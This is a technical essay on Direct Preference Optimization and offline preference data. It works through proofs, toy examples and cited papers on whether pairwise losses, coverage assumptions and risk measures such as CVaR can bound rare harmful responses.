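# What offline preference data can guarantee about rare harmful responses

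## Preference pairs, DPO and the risk of rare harm

In preference tuning, developers adjust a language model toward the responses that people, or another model used in their place, judge to be better. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference data consist of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simple way to tune on such comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling from the model during training.

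A developer may want assurance about harmful responses that the tuned model gives once in ten thousand or once in a million times. A fixed set of comparisons will contain few of those responses, and perhaps none.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but the theory of preference tuning treats a whole response as a single choice. The model is then a policy, which gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, with the probabilities for each prompt adding up to one. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this simplification reasonable because the only thing that changes as the model writes is the text so far. The number of possible responses is finite, but no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

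The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference tuning. The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of it and changes during tuning. The probability ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much tuning has changed the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 100 means that tuning has made the response 100 times as likely.

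A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the textbook procedure, developers sample both responses from the reference model and ask people to choose. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. Either way, the pairs are offline data, meaning that developers collect them before training and never add to them.

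On-policy sampling means drawing responses from the current policy during training. If training makes an odd response more likely, that response begins to turn up in the samples, where a person or a reward model can score it. This can't happen with offline data, because the responses are collected before training starts.

To get from choices to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

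$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The model rules out circular preferences. It also depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. This is a problem for safety because comparing an insult with a threat can show that the insult is better, but not whether both are unacceptable.

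### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The older procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses on-policy sampling to push the policy toward high scores. DPO starts from the same objective, which for each prompt is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

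The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, and the constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This average is over the policy's own responses, which makes it the reverse KL. Song and colleagues stress that evaluating it therefore requires sampling from the policy. The forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's responses, so samples collected in advance are enough.

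The objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the policy's responses. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down exponentially in its reward. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute.

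DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices leaves the DPO loss:

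$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently misranks.

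These pushes can be large. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At that setting, for the implicit reward to give a 95% preference probability, the preferred response's probability ratio must be $19^{10}$, or about six trillion, times the rejected one's. The loss constrains only this relative gap between the two listed responses, and it leaves the probabilities of unseen responses free, except that all probabilities must sum to one.

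### Measuring rare harm

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare harm matters in practice. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average. Tail risk is the risk of very bad, very unlikely outcomes like these. Average reward hides this risk because many good responses can outweigh one terrible one.

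Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure of tail risk from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* as a target for managing portfolios. For rewards, the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. As an example, two policies answer the same prompt. Policy A's responses get a reward of 8 or 10 with equal probability. For policy B, 99% of responses get 10, and the remaining 1% are harmful and get −90.

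| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 9 | 9 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 8 | −10 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 8 | −90 |

The −10 is the average over B's worst 5%, which consists of the 1% of responses that are harmful and another 4% that earn 10, so (1 × −90 + 4 × 10)/5 = −10. Uryasev works through such cases in the lecture slides *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*. When $\alpha$ cuts through a block of equal outcomes, only part of the block counts. Value at risk, an older measure, is just the threshold where the worst 5% ends. That threshold is 8 for A and 10 for B, so value at risk ranks B, the dangerous policy, higher.

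Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train with an equivalent formula that gets the split right automatically:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

Other methods build risk measures such as CVaR into DPO itself, as in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

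CVaR is sensitive to rare harm only when $\alpha$ is not too far above the frequency of the harm, or when the harm is severe enough to make up the difference. If B's harmful response came up once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, its CVaR at 5% would be 9.998, better than A's.

A claim to control "tail risk" means little until its author specifies which distribution the tail belongs to. Angell and colleagues separate the distribution of inputs that draw out harm from the distribution of outputs that a model gives to any one input. Suppose one policy responds harmfully to each prompt one time in a thousand, while another always responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and never to the rest. Their overall rates of harm are identical. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. With the rewards above and $\alpha$ at one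 in a thousand, that measure gives −90 for the first policy and 9.9 for the second. A CVaR taken over all prompts and responses together would give −90 for both.

The same distinction applies to testing. Many evaluations try a large number of prompts but sample only one or a few responses to each. Angell and colleagues warn that this can give false reassurance about any particular prompt, since for some queries a harmful output appears only after 10,000 samples or more. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, even 1,000 responses to it will all be harmless about 90% of the time.

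### Coverage

How much we can learn about a policy from a dataset depends on whether the source of the data would have produced the policy's responses. This is called coverage, and it is usually measured, again, by a probability ratio, the policy's probability for a response divided by the source's. If a policy gives some response 30% of the time and the source gives it 0.3% of the time, the ratio is 100, and the data contain about a hundredth as many examples of that response as the same number of samples from the policy would. Song and colleagues use the largest ratio over all responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio over the policy's responses, which is less strict.

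Theorists assume coverage of different strengths. The strongest, global coverage, bounds the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the source, for every policy that training might produce. If training could produce any policy, some policy would put all its weight on the source's least likely response, so the bound must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. For whole texts, that is too large to be useful without further structure. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. Single-policy coverage requires a bound only for the policy that the designers hope to match, such as a good policy that is also safe. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) formally defines this last condition for reinforcement learning in general.

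*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses a simple case to show why the strongest version can be needed. Suppose an algorithm estimates the average reward of several options from past data and picks the option with the highest estimate. An option with very few trials can have the highest estimate by luck, even when the data include many trials of a better one. To rule that out, every option needs enough trials. A pessimistic algorithm instead picks the option whose lowest plausible reward is highest, so it needs good data only on the option it is meant to match.

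Coverage describes the distribution that responses are sampled from, so a response can be well covered and still not appear in the dataset. If the reference model gives a particular harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 samples, and the dataset holds two samples for that prompt, the chance that the pair includes the harmful response is about one in 5,000.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee in this field is a theorem that, under stated assumptions and given $n$ preference pairs, the tuned policy's average reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability over the draw of the data. Typically $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage ratio. Jiang and Xie rightly insist on keeping such constants in view. If $C$ is a million, bringing $\sqrt{C/n}$ down to 0.1 takes a hundred million pairs.

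Most of these theorems concern the mean, and policies A and B have the same mean. A tail guarantee instead sets a proven upper limit on the probability or severity of rare harmful responses. A bound on the mean can yield a tail guarantee, but this takes a very large number of preference pairs. If the comparison policy always earns the top reward and a harmful response earns one unit less, an average shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ limits the rate of harm to $\varepsilon$. Limiting harm to one in a million responses at the square-root rate would then take about $C \times 10^{12}$ pairs.

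A good test score can be strong evidence about one finished policy on the prompts that the testers tried. If 3,000 independent responses to a prompt are all harmless, and the testers can recognize harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful responses to that prompt is below about one in a thousand. But the result does not carry over to other prompts or to the next model trained with the same method. A theorem about the method covers both, wherever its assumptions hold.

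Huang and colleagues ask whether offline tuning in general fails because the data lack the necessary information or because the algorithm uses the data poorly. For rare harm, both causes contribute. A loss computed only on offline pairs cannot by itself provide a tail guarantee for unseen responses, and reweighting the same pairs by risk does not change that. A risk term can help if it uses the reference model's probabilities or fresh samples from the policy, because it can then act on responses outside the pairs. How much it can guarantee still depends on coverage and on whether anyone recognizes the harm.

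The evidence comes from proofs, controlled experiments and measurements of finished models. Proofs show what a loss fails to rule out and what a remedy limits, under assumptions that real training may not meet. In controlled experiments, researchers change one part of the training at a time and track which responses gain or lose probability. Measurements of finished models show how often harm occurs after everything the developers did, but rarely which step was responsible.

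## Proofs of what a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Consider one prompt with three possible responses: a helpful one, an evasive one and a harmful one. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The developers have unlimited comparisons of the helpful response with the evasive one, and none that include the harmful one. The helpful response earns one unit more reward than the evasive one, so raters choose it 73% of the time. With β set to 1, the DPO loss is lowest when

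$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{helpful})}{0.5} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{evasive})}{0.499} = 1,$$

which means that the policy must give the helpful response about 2.72 times the probability of the evasive one. The harmful response does not enter this condition at all. Two very different policies meet it:

| | Helpful | Evasive | Harmful | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0 |
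| Policy C | 0.731 | 0.268 | 0.001 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| Policy D | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 5.90 |

Policy C leaves the harmful response as rare as before, while policy D produces it nine times out of ten. The two policies have exactly the same loss, so more comparisons of the same two responses will never distinguish them.

The KL column does separate them, but the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO doesn't rule out policy D. Policy D is the exact optimum of that objective for a reward function that places the harmful response 8.7 units above the helpful one. The derivation of DPO is sound, but this reward function fits the comparisons perfectly because raters never judged the harmful response.

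Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general result that if a policy minimizes the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all responses in the data by one common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the other responses in any way gives another minimizer. For a prompt with $N$ possible responses and a single preference pair, the loss fixes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and leaves $N-2$ degrees of freedom. More pairs determine the relative probabilities of all the responses they cover only if the comparisons link those responses. Comparing A with B and C with D fixes two ratios, but not how much probability goes to A and B together relative to C and D.

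### The published counterexamples

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an early example of this kind, comparing DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. The reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data hold one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum at $b = 0$ for any $a > 0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO would give (1, 0, 0), because its KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model never produces.

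Xu and colleagues derive a theorem from this example. Every policy that RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model and optimizing it exactly also minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach some policies that minimize the DPO loss. The second half depends on the reference model giving some response zero probability. If the reference model and a policy that minimizes the DPO loss both give every response nonzero probability, that policy is the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the comparisons equally well. Policy D is one such policy, so RLHF can also end up there if it happens to learn that reward function. The theorem therefore separates the two methods only on responses that the reference model can never produce.

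The example also relies on a comparison that no rater ever contradicts, which pushes the fitted reward gap to infinity. Xiong, Dong and colleagues avoid this in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) by assuming unlimited data with realistic disagreement. They prove that the loss on a pair is lowest exactly when the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same under the policy as under the ideal policy $\pi^*$. In the discussion after this lemma, they conclude that the loss does not constrain the policy on responses that the data source never produces. For DPO to converge to $\pi^*$, the source must be able to produce every response that $\pi^*$ can. This is demanding because $\pi^*$ can produce everything that the reference model can, including the harmful response in the opening example.

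Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is accurate on the data. They assume that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference model's responses. They also assume that the implicit reward has the correct constant for each prompt, which comparisons cannot determine. They prove (Proposition 4.1) that some policy meets these conditions but still scores minus infinity on the KL-regularized objective.

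The construction again has three responses, and the reference model never produces the third. The implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on the other two, so their probabilities are $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times what they are under $\pi^*$. The remaining probability, $1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, goes to the third response. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 10% at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at the default $\beta$ of 0.1.

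These shares are more informative than the score of minus infinity, which would be the same even if the third response were excellent and came up once in a billion times. Any probability on a response that the reference model never produces makes the KL infinite. The result proves that DPO can fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it doesn't by itself prove that the policy becomes harmful.

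Song and colleagues prove a similar result, Proposition 4.2, for identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. Here they assume the policy minimizes the loss exactly on unlimited data. The loss still fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses, so the third response can take any share of the total. They conjecture that other offline losses built on comparisons fail in the same way.

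These proofs all show that a bad minimizer exists. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that DPO may never output the policy that Song and colleagues construct. The objection is fair, and we can check it on the opening example. We give each response its own adjustable score and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Gradient descent raises the helpful score by half a unit, lowers the evasive one by the same amount, and leaves the harmful one unchanged. Training ends at (0.731, 0.268, 0.0009), which is almost policy C, with a slightly lower probability of harm than at the start.

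But this good outcome depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose instead that the preferred response starts at 0.01, the rejected one at 0.98 and an unseen one at 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, fitting a reward gap of just 0.46 raises the unseen response to 0.048, almost five times its starting probability. This happens because training lowers the probability of a very common response, and some of that probability moves to the unseen one. Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient step leaves unseen responses unchanged, and so does *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), but both calculations treat each response's probability as separately adjustable. When the probabilities must sum to one, unseen responses together gain whatever the pair loses.

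### Guarantees under coverage

Song and colleagues also prove when DPO does work. Under global coverage, with $C$ as the bound on the probability ratio, they show in Theorem 4.1 that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. The proof first bounds this shortfall by the error in reward differences between responses from $\pi^*$ and responses from the DPO policy. DPO controls that error only on responses from the reference model. Moving from one set of responses to the other multiplies the error by at most $C$.

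In the opening example, a toy case with three responses, $C$ is 1,000 because a policy could raise the harmful response's probability from 0.001 to 1. An average squared error of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 100, even though the helpful and evasive responses differ by only one unit.

The bound for RLHF can be much better. Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward $\hat r$ stays between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping it. RLHF's exact optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, and therefore

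$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]}{\beta} - \log Z \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. RLHF therefore stays within a known neighborhood of the reference model and needs coverage only for policies in it. In Theorem 4.2 the shortfall is again $O(C\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, but $C$ is now the local coverage constant, which is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller. DPO has no such limit because its loss does not stop the implicit reward from growing on unseen responses. Song and colleagues use this result to motivate a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabeled samples from the policy.

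The RLHF result relies on a bounded reward, but the bound does little to limit rare harm when $\beta$ is small. The reward model is trained on the same offline pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is still its average error over the reference model's responses. In the opening example, a reward model that gives the helpful response 0, the evasive one −1 and the harmful one 1 fits the comparisons perfectly and stays within $R' = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, clipping keeps the harmful response rare, and the RLHF optimum gives it only 0.4% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives it 98% of the time. On-policy sampling would then produce that response repeatedly, but the reward model would give it the top score each time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also make RLHF fail if the learned reward were unbounded.

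### Small probabilities in place of zeros

One objection is that these proofs depend on responses with a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model's softmax gives every token, and hence every response, a nonzero probability. If developers sampled unlimited pairs from the reference model, the data would include every response, and the loss would determine every ratio.

Every dataset is finite, though. Even if developers collected 100 pairs for the opening prompt, there would be an 82% chance that none of them included the harmful response. The opening example therefore applies whenever the dataset lacks the harmful response, even if the probability of sampling that response was above zero.

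Song and colleagues also give a result with a small number in place of the zero. One response has reference probability $1/n^4$, and the implicit reward overrates it by $n$ but is exact for every other response. The average squared error is $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, grows without limit, roughly like $n/\beta$.

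Take $n = 10$ and suppose that all true rewards are equal. The implicit reward has an average squared error of only 0.01, and the reference model gives the overrated response once in 10,000 times. The policy gives it 69% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$. This proof is the most relevant to rare harm because an error on a rare response barely affects average accuracy, but the policy amplifies that error exponentially.

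Even when the harmful response is in the data, it may appear only once or twice, so the result can depend on chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a counterexample with bounded rewards and a softmax policy, in which one chance label on a rarely sampled bad response misleads DPO. In the opening example, suppose that the harmful response appears in a single comparison, against the helpful one, and that its reward is three units lower. The rater still has a 5% chance of marking it as better. If so, the loss on this comparison keeps falling as the harmful response becomes more likely relative to the helpful one, and no other comparison counteracts this. Training to the exact minimum would put all the probability on the harmful response. Early stopping would prevent this, but the safety would then come from the stopping rule rather than the loss.

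Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a simulation with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. The preference data did not cover one of the responses, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. So DPO can favor uncovered responses that are already fairly common under the reference model.

### Generalization through shared parameters

The other main objection is that a neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response. Training on one pair therefore changes the probabilities of many other responses, and the probability of an unseen response can't vary independently of the rest. This is how preference tuning can improve answers to prompts that nobody labeled.

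In Example 6.1 from Song and colleagues, three responses have the feature vectors [1, 0], [1/2, 1/2] and [0, 1]. The policy has two weights, $w = [w_1, w_2]$, and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{w \cdot \phi}$, where $\phi$ is its feature vector. The reference weights are [1, 1], which makes all three responses equally likely. The data compare only the first two responses.

Suppose that raters prefer the second response to the first. (The reward printed in the paper makes the first one best, but the effect that Song and colleagues describe requires the opposite preference.) To widen the gap between the two, DPO lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount $t$. The three probabilities are then proportional to $e^{-t}$, $1$ and $e^{t}$:

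| Change in each weight, $t$ | First response (rejected) | Second response (preferred) | Third response (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The unseen third response ends up with most of the probability, and even the preferred response loses some. This is a simple case of likelihood displacement. The implicit reward gap between the first two responses is $\beta t$, so at $\beta = 0.1$, $t = 2$ gives a gap of 0.2. That gap corresponds to raters preferring the second response 55% of the time, so even this weak preference is enough to raise the third response's probability to 87%.

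This may be what the developers want. The second response's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same two features, the third response must be better than the second by as much as the second is better than the first. Song and colleagues count this as global coverage in the linear setting, because the first two feature vectors span the whole space. Comparisons of the first two responses are then enough to learn the reward of every response, up to a constant.

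The table is the same regardless of what the third response contains. Suppose the first response is a refusal, the second a general explanation and the third a set of detailed instructions. If the prompt asks how to repair a bicycle, raters prefer the explanation to the refusal, and the instructions are better still. If the prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, raters might also prefer a harmless general explanation to a blunt refusal. The comparisons would then be identical for both prompts, so the push toward detailed instructions would be too.

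Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In one simulation, they gave 100 responses 16 shared features, built the true reward from the same features, and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the other, they used 500 responses without shared features and drew pairs from half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, even though it had no information about their rewards. The first result is encouraging, but the reward in that simulation fits the features perfectly by design.

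Real language models lie somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one preference pair and found that the likelihood of most other responses hardly changed, while a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. Because actual networks generalize in this way, the claim that DPO can do anything on unseen responses is too strong for them. But a guarantee would require that the features which predict reward on the compared responses also predict it on the harmful ones, and comparisons without any harmful responses can't test that.

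### Later theory on coverage and data

Shared parameters can also cause failures when coverage is perfect. Gopalan and colleagues show that when no setting of the parameters can express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward function that the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model produces them equally often. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and produces the responses in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

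If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases $\theta$ to match them. At $\beta = 2$ it settles near $\theta = 0.5$. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.88, even though the labels are unbiased and unlimited and every response is well covered. Coverage alone is therefore not enough. This is consistent with the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove under global coverage, because they also assume that the implicit reward closely fits the true one. The loss weights pairs by how often they appear, and few pairs include a rare harmful response, so when a policy can't fit every pair, fitting those few does little to lower the loss.

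*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of every purely offline method for learning from preferences. The bound depends on coverage, so a better offline loss can't remove the need for coverage in the worst case. The proof uses a reference policy built to be as unhelpful as possible, so typical problems may be easier, but the bound still limits any guarantee that must hold for all problems.

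Several recent papers try to repair the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem "likelihood underdetermination". They rewrite the DPO loss as a sum that includes a regularizer, a term that restrains the policy, and show that standard DPO uses an oversimplified version of it. Restoring the full regularizer removes the underdetermination and settles where the probability goes, but we still can't tell from it whether a response that nobody has judged is harmful.

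*C2-DPO* (2025) adds a constraint on the two responses in each pair. In its simplest form, their combined probability must stay the same as under the reference model, so one can rise only if the other falls. In the opening example, this rules out policy D, because the helpful and evasive responses must keep a combined probability of 0.999. The constraint is much weaker for whole texts. Two particular long responses might have a combined probability of $10^{-50}$, and holding that fixed leaves practically all of the probability free to move.

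*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) instead adds a margin, an extra gap that the preferred response must achieve, which is larger when both responses are unlikely. To give training a stable target, the final loss uses a margin that does not depend on the policy being trained. This margin changes the target ratio of the two responses' probabilities, but the loss still depends only on their ratio, so policies like C and D still have the same loss.

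Developers can also change the data. Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. For a response that appears in neither group, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

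Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. They support this with experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. When the rejected responses were always the worst available, improving the preferred responses from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred responses were always the best available, replacing high-quality rejected responses with the worst ones raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

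This advice is useful for improving average quality, which the benchmark measures, but it would be risky for preventing rare harm. A harmful response in a preference dataset will usually be on the rejected side, so a developer who stopped collecting varied rejected responses would lose most of the data about harm.

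## What a risk term can and cannot reach

A developer who worries about rare harm might replace the average loss over pairs with something more cautious, such as the CVaR of the losses, or add a penalty for risk. The counterexamples may suggest that this is futile, and that unseen responses stay free whatever risk term the developer adds. That claim is true of many published methods, but it is false in general. A term's reach depends on which probabilities go into it:

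| Input to the term | What the term can fix about unseen responses |
|---|---|
| Differences between the two responses in a pair | Nothing |
| The probability of each data response by itself | Their total probability |
| The whole next-token distribution at each position in a data response | The probability of the token at which a new response departs from the data |
| Responses sampled from the current policy | The probability of any response that turns up in the samples |

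The table applies to a policy that can set each probability freely. In a real network, any term also affects other responses through shared parameters, but nothing in the term controls how it affects them.

### Differences within a pair

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, give a general form that covers most DPO-style losses. The loss on each pair is a function of $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$. The function may vary from pair to pair, so it can include the reference model's probabilities, a safety label or a margin.

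As with DPO itself, rescaling the probabilities of all seen responses to a prompt by one constant leaves every difference unchanged, and with it the loss $\ell_i$ on every pair. Any quantity of the form

$$F(\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n)$$

therefore stays the same too. $F$ can be the average, the CVaR at any level, the maximum, or the entropic risk $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\lambda \ell_i}\big)$, which weights large losses exponentially. No risk measure over pair losses can therefore separate policies C and D from the three-response example.

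The tail of the pair losses comes from pairs in the dataset. With 1,000 pairs, the CVaR at 5% is the average loss on the 50 pairs that the policy fits worst. It contains no information about the worst 5% of the responses the policy would produce.

Tail weighting can still help with harmful responses that are in the data. If 1% of pairs contain one and the policy fits those pairs badly, CVaR at 5% raises their share of the total weight from 1% to as much as 20%. But the weighting selects pairs by loss, not harm, and a pair can have a high loss because the rater made an unusual choice. In the three-response example, raters prefer the helpful response to the evasive one 73% of the time. Under any policy that reflects this preference, the worst half of the losses includes the 27% of comparisons that went the other way, and these make up more than half of the weight. The CVaR at 50% is lowest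 when the policy keeps the two responses at their reference ratio, so minimizing it removes a real preference from the policy and constrains the harmful response no more than before.

Distributionally robust versions of DPO are closely related to CVaR. They minimize the loss under the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. CVaR does the same over distributions that give no pair more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies this approach to shifts in the prompts, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to the label of each pair. If the estimated preference probability is $q$, the worst case within a radius $\rho$ moves it by $\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$. For $q = 0.73$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the probability falls to 0.59, and the reward gap that the policy should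 learn falls from 1 to about 0.37. This is sensible protection against noisy labels, but the policy still learns only a reward gap between two responses in the data.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers two versions of its method. The KL divergence version can only reweight pairs developers have already collected. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so its worst case can in principle include altered pairs with new text. But the loss on an altered pair still depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and no rater has judged the new text. *TPO* (2026) perturbs groups, labels and the numerical representations of prompts, but explicitly holds the response pair fixed.

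Safety-weighted losses mostly change the labels or the target gap. SafeDPO, as Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it, uses a safety label for each response. It swaps the two responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and it adds a margin when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one. *BSO* (2026) notes that this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the underlying objective. Swapping makes the unsafe responses in mixed pairs less likely. But SafeDPO discards every pair in which both responses are unsafe, so a harmful response that appears only in such pairs is effectively unseen.

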